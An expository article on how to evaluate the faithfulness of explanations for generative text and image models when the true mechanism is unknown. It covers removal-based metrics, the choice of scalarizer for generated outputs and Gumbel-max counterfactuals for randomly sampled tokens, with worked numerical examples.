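# How to evaluate explanations of generative models when the true mechanism is unknown

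## Faithfulness and how it is measured for classifiers

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content by drawing from a probability distribution it has learned from examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models, as do systems that turn written descriptions into pictures. An explanation of such a model is any claim about why it produced a particular output. People want explanations so they can trace a bad answer to its source or decide whether to trust a good-looking one. An explanation that gets the cause wrong helps with neither. Researchers developed most methods for checking explanations on classifiers, which are simpler models that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, and give a probability for each class. Methods for checking explanations of generated text and images start from that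 work.

### Generated outputs and the ways to explain them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure then picks a token, usually at random but favouring likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each pick becomes part of the input to every later round.

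Many image generators work by repeated denoising. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and adjust the model until it can estimate the added noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate and repeats, often for dozens of steps. The user's description steers each step. The same description with different starting noise gives a different picture.

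Suppose a user gives a chatbot the line "The lamp burned low beside the bed" and asks for a second line that rhymes. The chatbot writes "and half the letter lay unread". One way to explain this output is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input (or, in some methods, each training example) influenced it. An attribution might give "bed" a score of 0.7, "lamp" a much lower score and "the" almost zero. Another way is a self-explanation, in which the model that produced the output gives a reason in words. If the user asks why it chose that line, the chatbot may reply that it wanted a rhyme for "bed" that kept the quiet mood.

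The remaining option is to describe the computation inside the network between input and output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's post about the study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model writes rhyming verse by choosing the word that will end the line and then building a sentence that leads to it. If the couplet above came about in the same way, the model chose the last word, "unread", before it wrote "and half the letter lay". The attribution to "bed" could be right even if the remark about the quiet mood is made up, so each explanation needs its own check.

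### Faithful, convincing, and right about the world

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that best fit this problem. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Many papers call faithfulness "fidelity". An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the paper illustrates the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge weighs reasons that played no part in the prediction, whereas a clumsy explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

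Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the outputs with highlighted content words, and their results improve, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

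Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's answer is correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer reports what caused it, which is often what a developer wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out scoring explanations against human labels of the correct reasons, because those labels record how the task should be done and the model may do it another way. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that highlights the road scores lower if the grader compares it with a box that a person drew around the car, even though it may have correctly identified what the classifier used.

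*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation is therefore quite believable as a report on the classifier, even though it is absurd as a theory of atheism. A reader who rejected it as absurd would have missed the fault in the data.

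### What is missing when there is no ground truth

Whoever holds a generative model can inspect its entire computation, even though the phrase "no ground truth" suggests that the mechanism is hidden. They have every weight (the numbers that training adjusts), can record the random choices, and can replay the computation and read off each intermediate value. A printout of all this would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would be useless because, as *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports, a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

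An explanation is useful because it is shorter than a full record of the model's computation, so it must leave things out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. There is no agreed shorter description that establishes which of the billions of operations matter, which belong together, and what to call them. If an attribution method assigns 0.7 to the word "bed", for example, there is no true value to check it against. Outsiders who study a commercial model usually lack its weights too, but access to the weights would not provide that value. Small decision trees are an exception because the path from input to output is short enough to read, which makes them useful for checking the metrics themselves.

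Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "without ground truth" to mean that people disagree about what a good explanation is, which is a different problem from not knowing the true mechanism. The engineer of a self-driving car may want a long, detailed explanation, while the driver wants one that can be understood at a glance. Anyone designing explanations has to deal with this disagreement, but resolving it would settle only the length and vocabulary, and they would still have to check whether the explanation is accurate.

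Every short explanation loses information, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for searching for such inputs and then calling the whole method unfaithful, because any method would eventually fail this test. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in one region of inputs but not in another. They don't specify exactly how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

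### The standard metrics

Without an answer key, researchers test what ought to follow if an explanation were right. One family of tests applies when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules or a weighted sum, that imitates the large one. This small model is a surrogate, and the test is how closely its outputs agree with those of the original. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of the mathematical definitions in the field, give the general form:

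average disagreement = (1/N) × Σ L(f(x), g(x))

Here f is the original model, g is the surrogate, the sum runs over N inputs x, and L is any measure of how much two outputs differ. If L is 0 when both models predict the same class and 1 otherwise, then a surrogate that matches the original on 930 of 1,000 inputs has a disagreement of 0.07, or 93% agreement.

A small model can seldom imitate a large one everywhere, so Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for agreement near the input in question. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), deletes random subsets of words from a text, records the original model's probability for each altered text, and fits a weighted sum over a limited number of words to those records. The fit minimises

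local error = Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered text and w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks as the distance D between z and the original text x grows. The constant σ sets how fast it shrinks, and with it how large a neighbourhood counts as "near". The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation, and the error that remains tells the user how far to believe it. Some behaviour is out of reach from the start. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, and no list of important patches can express that.

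Inferring that a surrogate is faithful from its agreement with a model requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is false, since a lookup table and a program that carries digits can return the same sums. Yang and colleagues note that surrogates usually work differently from the models they stand in for. High agreement therefore shows only that the surrogate predicts the model well on the inputs tested. Low agreement is more informative, because a surrogate that gets the model's outputs wrong cannot fully explain how the model produces them.

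Related stability tests check whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. These tests can expose an erratic method, but a method that returned the same explanation for every input would pass, so stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

For attributions, the usual test is removal. If certain words produced the answer, taking them out should weaken it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting passages, turned this into two scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the classifier gives its chosen class on the full text x, r for the words that the explanation picks out, and x∖r for the text without them. Then:

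comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Suppose a classifier reads a film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, and an explanation cites the words "superb" and "moving". Without those two words the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. With only those two words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores favour the explanation, because removing the cited words lowers the probability a lot and removing everything else barely changes it. If the explanation had cited "the" and "film" instead, the probability might be 0.89 without them and 0.52 with only them, which would make comprehensiveness 0.01 and sufficiency 0.38. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a low score means that the words do suffice. Subhash and colleagues rename it "(in)sufficiency".

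A negative comprehensiveness score means that the classifier became more confident after the cited words were removed, which is odd if they were the reason for its answer. Subhash and colleagues restate both scores with absolute values, so a word that counted against the answer gets the same credit as one that counted for it. "Comprehensiveness" scores in two papers can therefore measure different quantities.

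An attribution scores every word, so someone has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number, for each dataset, to the average length of the passages that the annotators had marked. Human judgement comes back in by this route, if only to fix a length. Their alternative avoids a single cut-off. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the result:

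average comprehensiveness = (1/(B + 1)) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖r_k)]

where B is the number of cut-offs, here five, r_k is the set of words removed at cut-off k, and k runs from 0 (nothing removed) to B. They compute average sufficiency in the same way.

These averages mean little by themselves, because some classifiers lose confidence whichever words one deletes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored a random ranking of the words. On film reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for the random ranking. It was 0.129 for attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much it draws on each word. But the attention weights matched the annotators' markings better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the two measures ranked LIME and attention in opposite order.

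The gap was wider on articles about medical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the annotators, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking, but removing the words it ranked highest changed the classifier's confidence about as little as removing random words did (−0.002 against −0.001). The classifier was poor, so its confidence may have had little room to fall, and the film reviews are better evidence. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

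For images, Petsiuk and colleagues drew the removal test as a curve. The deletion metric ranks the pixels by importance, removes them from the top down, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve:

deletion score = ∫ p(x with the top fraction t removed) dt, for t from 0 to 1

A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so the area under the curve is small. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.27. A poor ranking of the same pixels that gave 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 would score about 0.54. The insertion metric starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds pixels from the top of the ranking down. Here, a larger area is better, because the important pixels should raise the class probability quickly.

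Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with some other value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, which gave higher scores to all the methods they compared. Both choices are reasonable, but Subhash and colleagues warn that the replacement value significantly affects the score. A deletion score from a paper that painted pixels grey is therefore not comparable with one from a paper that blurred them.

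### What these metrics depend on

Every formula above needs the output to be one number. For a classifier, that number is the probability of the class it chose. Petsiuk and colleagues define the model as a function that returns a single confidence score, and they can include an image-captioning model only by using the probability of the next word, given the caption so far. Object detectors output boxes with labels, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) had to replace the class probability with a score for how similar the detections on the masked picture were to the original detection. For a poem or a picture, someone must choose a scalarizer, a function that turns a generated output into one number.

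The output also has to be repeatable. In the film review, the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 counts as the effect of removing two words because the classifier would have returned 0.90 again on the unchanged text. A chatbot given the same line about the lamp twice may answer "and half the letter lay unread" the first time and "while rain kept time above my head" the second. Some of the difference after a removal is therefore due to chance, and we can't tell how much from a single before-and-after comparison.

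Removal tests also give the model inputs it would not normally receive, such as sentences with gaps, two stray words, or a photograph with grey patches. The comparison is fair only if the model handles these as it handles ordinary inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a case where it does not. If the pixels restored to a blank canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon, and the score then reflects the shape of the restored area. Similarly, a fall in confidence can mean that the removed words mattered, or only that the broken sentence was unlike anything in the training data.

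Lastly, the causes have to be separable, so that removing one shows what it contributed. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", and either word alone keeps the probability at 0.88. An explanation that cites only "superb" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which suggests the word has almost no effect, because "magnificent" is enough to keep the probability high. The phrase "not bad" has the opposite problem, because it is praise only when both words are present. Subhash and colleagues observe that when features interact, a list of separate scores cannot capture how they work together, however it is ranked. Generated text adds another interaction, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Deleting a word from the prompt can therefore change the end of a reply by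 changing its beginning.

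## What number stands for a generated output

The target quantity is the number whose change an explanation has to account for. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the probability of its chosen class, but a generated text or picture has many possible targets. For a reply about medicine, they include the probability of one word, the probability of the whole reply, whether it names a certain drug, and a score for how polite it is. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so a faithfulness score for a generated output is meaningless unless whoever reports it names the target.

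Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, warn that many explanation methods for predictive models may not transfer to outputs as complex as images and long texts. Researchers need evidence that the choice of number to represent an output matters. If every sensible number ranked the parts of a prompt in the same order, they could use whichever took the least compute.

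### Four questions about one output

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five things a reader must know to interpret an attribution score: the number it explains, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates, and which features may receive credit. In the paper's example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". A user could ask at least four different questions about that output.

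One question is why the model wrote a particular token, such as "noir". The target number is then log p(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt, y_t is the token and y_<t is everything the model wrote before it. Nguyen explained "noir" with Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from a blank to the actual text and adds up how strongly the target number responds to each token along the way. When both the prompt and the model's earlier words could receive credit, most of it went to the model's words, "Le chien est". When he held those words fixed and let only the prompt receive credit, most of it went to "black". Both results are correct, because the French words make a French adjective likely and "black" determines which one.

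Nguyen then ran the method on 120 questions from a public dataset, using the language model OLMoE. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. A developer tracing an invented fact in a summary might see high scores on the preceding words of the summary and conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores measure only what helped to predict the next token, given everything before it. The developer might then adjust how the model picks its words when the problem was a passage in the document.

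Some tokens are hardly worth explaining. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that function words such as "the" often depend little on the text before them. For such a token, any explanation can pass a faithfulness test without telling the user much.

A user might instead ask why the model wrote this whole sequence. The usual target is the log-probability of the complete output, which is a sum over its tokens:

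log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise defines attribution for one particular generated sequence. These attributions are for the exact wording, so an equally good French sentence with the same meaning would count as a different output.

Often the user cares about the content and would accept any wording. The target would then be the probability of saying that the dog is black, added up over every sentence that says so:

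p(content | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all outputs y that express the content

Nobody can list all those sentences, so researchers use stand-ins. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats each sentence as a "concept" and trains a separate network to score how well sentences in the prompt and sentences in the output fit together. The paper describes its method as observational, not causal, which is a serious limit because a prompt sentence can fit an output sentence well even if the model never used it.

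A user may also want to explain the distribution of outputs, meaning the probability of each possible reply to a prompt. For example, they may want to know why stories from one prompt so often contain dragons. In a user study for *Beyond One Output* (2026), participants compared sets of outputs from two prompts and judged, among other things, which set more often mentioned a given place or creature. If 14 of 20 stories from one prompt mention a dragon and 5 of 20 from the other do, the number to explain is the difference, 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, which can't be measured from a single story. This comparison shows how the outputs of the two prompts differ, but not which words in the prompts caused the difference. For single tokens, Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities across the whole vocabulary, or across the few most likely tokens, instead of the one token the model generated.

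### Scalarizers

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced the term "scalarizer" and compared six of them. Their framework, MExGen, alters parts of a prompt and measures what happens to the output. It starts with whole sentences and then moves to phrases or words within the sentences that matter most. If the model's token probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the mean log-probability of the original output:

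S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(y°_t | y°_<t, x)

Here y° is the original output, ℓ is its length in tokens, and x is the altered prompt. The model processes the altered prompt followed by the original output, without generating new text, and the researcher records the probability of each token in that output. When ℓ = 1, the formula gives the log-probability of a class, so it extends the number people already use for classifiers.

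The other five scalarizers need only text. The model generates a new output from the altered prompt, and the scalarizer measures how similar it is to the original output. Several use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new output with the original |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between one embedding for each text |
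| BERT (BERTScore) | Matches the tokens of the two texts by their embeddings in context and grades the matches |
| BART (BARTScore) | Mean log-probability that a separate model gives to the original output after reading the new one |
| SUMM | Close to BARTScore, with a summarization model, following code in the SHAP software library |
| Log NLI | Log-odds, from a separate model, that the original output entails the new one; can also include the reverse direction |

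Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried these scalarizers on a small model that summarizes news articles and a somewhat larger one that answers questions about a paragraph. They compared the resulting explanations by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scalarizers put the parts of the prompt in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between BERTScore and SUMM explanations was 0.75 for summaries and 0.83 for question answering. BARTScore and SUMM gave very similar rankings, as expected, since both used the same separate model. Sim and BERTScore also gave similar rankings, while those from log-probability clearly differed from the rest.

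These correlations are high, but two rankings can correlate this strongly and still disagree about which sentence was most important. For example, two rankings of five sentences that differ only in swapping the top two have a correlation of 0.9. It is also unclear why the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.83, because the two experiments used different attribution methods, models and tasks.

The choice of scalarizer also matters when someone grades the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens from each article and plotted how far BERTScore, log-probability and BARTScore fell. When they graded by log-probability or BARTScore, the explanation built with the same scalarizer generally did best. A comparison of two explanation methods therefore partly reflects which one was built with the scalarizer used for grading, and a researcher could make a favoured method look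 better by grading with that method's own scalarizer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues guarded against this by grading with the number that the rival methods targeted. For the news summarizer this was log-probability, and the area under the curve was 14.7 for their two main methods and 10.7 for the rival PartitionSHAP. Higher is better because the curve plots the fall in log-probability. In some cases a version of MExGen built on BERTScore also beat PartitionSHAP when they graded both by log-probability. So the quality of attributions depends on more than the scalarizer.

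A survey also compared the two choices, with 88 participants after screening, all machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw two highlighted versions of news articles and chose which better explained how the model had produced the summary. With one attribution method, 54.5% chose the BERTScore version and 35.2% chose the log-probability version. With another, 60.2% chose the BERTScore version and 34.1% chose the log-probability version. The remaining participants found the two versions identical.

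Monteiro Paes and colleagues took this to imply that, in some cases, having only the text may be as good as having the probabilities. The survey can't support that, because participants could judge only plausibility. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the survey measured perception and not necessarily fidelity. People may have liked the BERTScore highlights because BERTScore compares meanings, roughly as a person does when matching a summary to an article.

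### The dose and the tone

A small made-up case shows how two reasonable numbers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers a patient in 20 tokens. Its prompt contains a drug leaflet, which supplies the dose, and a letter from the clinic, whose gentle tone the answer copies. Without the leaflet, the token that states the dose loses 4.0 in log-probability and the other 19 tokens lose nothing. Without the letter, the wording becomes a little less likely throughout, and every token loses 0.5. The mean losses are:

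leaflet: (4.0 + 19 × 0)/20 = 0.2

letter: (20 × 0.5)/20 = 0.5

Mean log-probability therefore ranks the letter first. Adding the losses instead of averaging them doesn't help, because the totals are 4.0 for the leaflet and 10.0 for the letter. When the chatbot writes new answers, it gives a different dose without the leaflet and the same dose, more bluntly, without the letter. A measure that checks whether the medical advice is the same scores removing the leaflet as a large change and removing the letter as no change, so it ranks the leaflet first.

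Both rankings are correct. The letter did more to make the output's exact wording likely, while the leaflet did more to determine what it tells the patient to take. A pharmacist investigating a wrong dose needs the ranking by content, because the ranking by mean log-probability would lead her to the letter instead of the leaflet.

To rank the dose first for the right reason, a scalarizer must count a changed dose as a bigger difference than a swapped synonym. Even one designed to compare meanings may not do this. When only the dose changes, 19 of the answer's 20 tokens still match, so BERTScore may rate the two answers as nearly the same. Taking the largest loss on any one token would put the leaflet first, at 4.0 against 0.5, but it would give just as much weight to a source that only made the model more likely to write "pills" than "tablets".

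### Images

A picture has no words to compare, so researchers usually measure how far a new picture lies from the original. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, does this for editing models, which take a photograph and an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". Her method, gSMILE, leaves words out of the instruction and has the model edit the same photograph again. It then turns each result into an embedding with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The number to explain is

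Δ = W(original output, new output)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of values into the other. gSMILE then fits a weighted regression over the words, as LIME does, with Δ in place of the class probability.

Dehghani chose embeddings because comparing pixels may pick up only surface features such as colour. Embeddings suit a user who asks why the street is covered in snow, but pixels might be better for one who asks why the picture turned blue. A distance also measures only how much the picture changed, not in what way. Suppose that leaving out one word gives a sunny street, and leaving out another gives a snowy street with different houses. Both pictures could be equally far from the original, although only the first omission removed the snow. To find out which word produced the snow, a user would need a number that measures how much snow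 is in each picture.

The thesis also reports "fidelity", meaning how well the regression reproduces Δ. Dehghani tested several distances on text, using an OpenAI GPT model and the prompt "What is the meaning of life?". The weighted R², the share of the variation in Δ that the regression captures, ranged from 0.32 with cosine distances to 0.71 with Wasserstein distances, and she adopted the Wasserstein version partly for this reason. But the regression predicts a different quantity under each distance. A higher R² shows that a weighted sum of words fits one distance more easily, and doesn't measure whether that distance captures what the user wanted explained. The result also depended heavily on the number of altered prompts, as R² fell from 0.71 with about 30 to 0.34 with 64.

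### Whether log-probability settles the matter

One could argue that there is no need to search for a number, because a language model already supplies log-probabilities. The model picks its tokens from these probabilities, so they are closer to its working than a similarity score from another network. Using them also doesn't require choosing an embedding model or generating a new text. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations built on log-probability did well under all three grading numbers, and they recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

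Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build an attribution score on this basis. For a response r and one token of the prompt, the score is

A = log [ p(r | full prompt) / p(r | prompt with that token unknown) ]

If the response has probability 0.08 with the full prompt and 0.02 when the token is unknown, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Shilpika and colleagues calculate the second probability by averaging over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability given the words on both sides. This avoids the broken sentences that deleting the token would create, which make ordinary removal tests hard to interpret. The score also has no settings for a researcher to adjust.

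Log-probability is hard to improve on for explaining why the model produced this exact text, but it can mislead about why the model gave that content, because the same content can be worded in different ways. Suppose a chatbot's prompt includes a line asking for brief replies, and the chatbot gives "Take two tablets" and "You should take two tablets" a probability of 0.30 each. Without that line, the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.50. The log-probability of the short reply falls by log 3, about 1.10, so the request for brevity looks important. But the probability of the advice, in either wording, is 0.60 in both cases. The good all-round results in the MExGen experiments don't rule out this problem, because news summaries often reuse the article's own words, so a change in their content will usually change the wording too.

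Longer outputs widen the letter's lead over the leaflet. If the clinic's answer had 200 tokens, the mean loss from removing the leaflet would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02, although the dose would be just as wrong. The letter's mean loss would stay at 0.5. With total loss instead of the mean, the leaflet would stay at 4.0 but the letter would rise to 100. Repetition causes another problem, because the formula scores each token with the original answer's earlier tokens in place. If the answer states the dose twice, the second mention stays probable even without the leaflet, since the model can copy it from the first.

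Many commercial models return only text. Some also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that these may not be enough, because an altered prompt can make the original words so improbable that they drop off the list. They found that BERTScore matched the log-probability ranking most closely on the summarizer and tied with SUMM for the closest match on the question-answering model. Someone who studies a text-only model therefore has to choose a scalarizer without log-probabilities from that model to check the choice against.

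Choosing the number also leaves the other items on Nguyen's list open. His two explanations of "noir" used the same log-probability and differed only in which tokens could receive credit. Nguyen adds that for a whole output, the faithfulness test should score the original text again under the altered prompt, because generating a new text tests something different. This rule is clear for people who want to explain wording, but the pharmacist in the dose example would have to break it and generate a new text, because she needs to know what the chatbot would have told the patient without the leaflet.

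### Choices that remain once the number is fixed

Amara and colleagues list 17 challenges in explaining generated text, and most of them remain whichever scalarizer researchers choose. Six arise in building test sentences. Researchers must choose a next token worth explaining, find the words that determine it, choose a type of edit, choose replacement words, separate an edit's effect on the prediction from its direct effect on the explanation, and measure how much the explanation changed. Four arise in producing the explanation: random sampling, the splitting of words into tokens, the loss of detail when scores are reduced to a list of kept words, and the cut-off for that list. The other seven arise in grading the explanation. Researchers know only part of the right answer, and they must decide how good an explanation has to be. Removing words creates unnatural inputs, explanations of different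 lengths are hard to compare, and there is no set threshold for how much the prediction must change to count. It is also hard to vary grammar without varying meaning, or to cover every type of edit.

Splitting a word into pieces can change its rank, because the rank then depends on how the pieces' scores are combined. In an example from Amara and colleagues, a tokenizer breaks "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". Suppose these pieces score 0.5 and 0.1, and a neighbouring word scores 0.4. Averaging the pieces' scores, as Amara and colleagues suggest, gives "Himalayas" 0.3 and ranks it below its neighbour, while summing them gives it 0.6 and ranks it above.

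Whether a prediction counts as changed depends on whether the test compares wording or meaning. Amara and colleagues expect "After dinner, they are not" and "After dinner, none of them is" to lead to the same next word, "hungry", with equal importance on the negation. If a model continued one with "starving" instead, a test for identical tokens would record a change, but a test of meaning might not.

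## Counterfactuals for outputs that are sampled at random

Suppose the pharmacist in the dose example runs the chatbot again without the leaflet and gets a different dose. Chance alone could explain the difference. Amara and colleagues point out that changing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can change the output and with it the whole explanation.

### Two questions about a changed output

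The pharmacist could be asking how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose with and without the leaflet. Or she could be asking whether this patient, who got a wrong dose, would have got the right one without the leaflet.

These questions belong to different levels of Judea Pearl's framework for causal reasoning. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) apply its three levels to language models in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Association concerns patterns in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes part of the system, and the "how often" question belongs here. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a past case had something been different.

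A medical trial can show that a drug raises the survival rate, but not whether a particular survivor would have died without it. Explaining a single randomly sampled output raises the same problem. To calculate a counterfactual, a researcher works out what randomness could have led to the observed outcome, changes the factor being studied, and reruns the system with the same randomness. For a language model, this requires an assumption about how randomness selects each token, because the network supplies only the probabilities.

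### The Gumbel-max construction

The usual assumption comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Applied to tokens, it works as follows:

1. For each token i, draw a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it to g_i = −log(−log u_i). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add g_i to log p_i, where p_i is the token's probability.
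3. Output the token with the highest total.
4. For the counterfactual, keep every g_i, replace each p_i with the token's probability after the edit, and again output the token with the highest total.

Steps 1 to 3 select each token with exactly its probability p_i, so nobody could tell this sampler from another with the same probabilities by looking at its outputs.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an edit to the prompt changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the noise values are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the totals of log probability and noise before the edit are −0.49, −0.20 and −1.01, so the model outputs B. With the same noise after the edit, the totals are −1.41, −0.20 and −0.09, so it outputs C. The edit didn't change B's probability, but it raised C's enough for C's total to exceed B's.

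If nobody recorded the noise, a researcher can draw many sets of noise values, keep those that produce the observed token, and carry out step 4 with each. This gives a probability for each counterfactual token instead of a single answer.

Oberst and Sontag chose this construction because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. If the model output token i, the counterfactual output can be a different token j only if the edit multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, an observed B could become C but not A, and an observed C would always stay C because the edit multiplied its probability by the largest factor.

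They developed the method to examine a computer-generated treatment policy for simulated sepsis patients. Their learned model of the disease implied that many patients who died would have lived under the policy. This was wrong, partly because the model lacked blood sugar readings. Researchers who can run a language model can compute its token probabilities exactly instead of estimating them, but their choice of sampler is still an assumption.

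### How often does the token change?

Different ways of linking the two draws give different answers for the same edit. If the draws are independent, the chance of getting the same token twice is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.29

so the token changes with probability 0.71.

With shared Gumbel noise, token i wins both times only if its total beats every rival's total before and after the edit. Write q_i for its probability after the edit. For each rival j, this requires

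g_i > g_j + log max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)

This is the same as winning a single Gumbel draw in which token i has weight 1 and each rival has weight max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i). The chance of winning is 1 divided by the sum of the weights. Adding up over the tokens gives a formula that Moulton and Jiang (2018), in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, proved for an equivalent sampler:

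chance of the same token = Σ_i 1 / Σ_j max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)

For A, the weights are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives 1/5 = 0.200. For B, they are 1.667, 1 and 1.667, which gives 1/4.333 = 0.231. For C, they are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which gives 1/5 = 0.200. The sum is 0.631, so the token changes with a probability of about 0.37.

However the draws are linked, the chance that both give token i is at most the smaller of p_i and q_i. The chance of the same token is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.70, and the chance of a change is at least 0.30. Keeping every B and C and changing A to C 60% of the time reaches this minimum. A then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and C has 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, as required. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) calls a link that reaches the minimum an optimal coupling. The minimum chance of a change equals the total variation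 distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Another common sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as the token's probability. It then draws a single number and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. If the order is A, B, C, then B occupies 0.5 to 0.8 before the edit and 0.2 to 0.5 after it, so reusing the number turns every B into C. If the order is A, C, B, then B occupies 0.7 to 1 both before and after the edit, so every B stays B. Oberst and Sontag use a similar example, with four categories, to show that an arbitrary ordering can determine the counterfactual.

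| Link between the two draws | Chance the token changes | Chance an observed B stays B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| One shared number, order A, B, C | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Coupling that changes least | 0.30 | 1 |

The two distributions are the same in every row, so no number of runs could show which row is right. Oberst and Sontag say such assumptions "cannot be tested by data".

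There are still reasons to prefer one row to another. The coupling that changes least has to be built for a particular pair of distributions, whereas a researcher can draw Gumbel noise before choosing an edit and reuse it for every edit. Moulton and Jiang also proved that if a sampler keeps the token the same more often than shared Gumbel noise does for one pair of distributions, it must keep it the same less often for another pair that is at least as similar by their measure.

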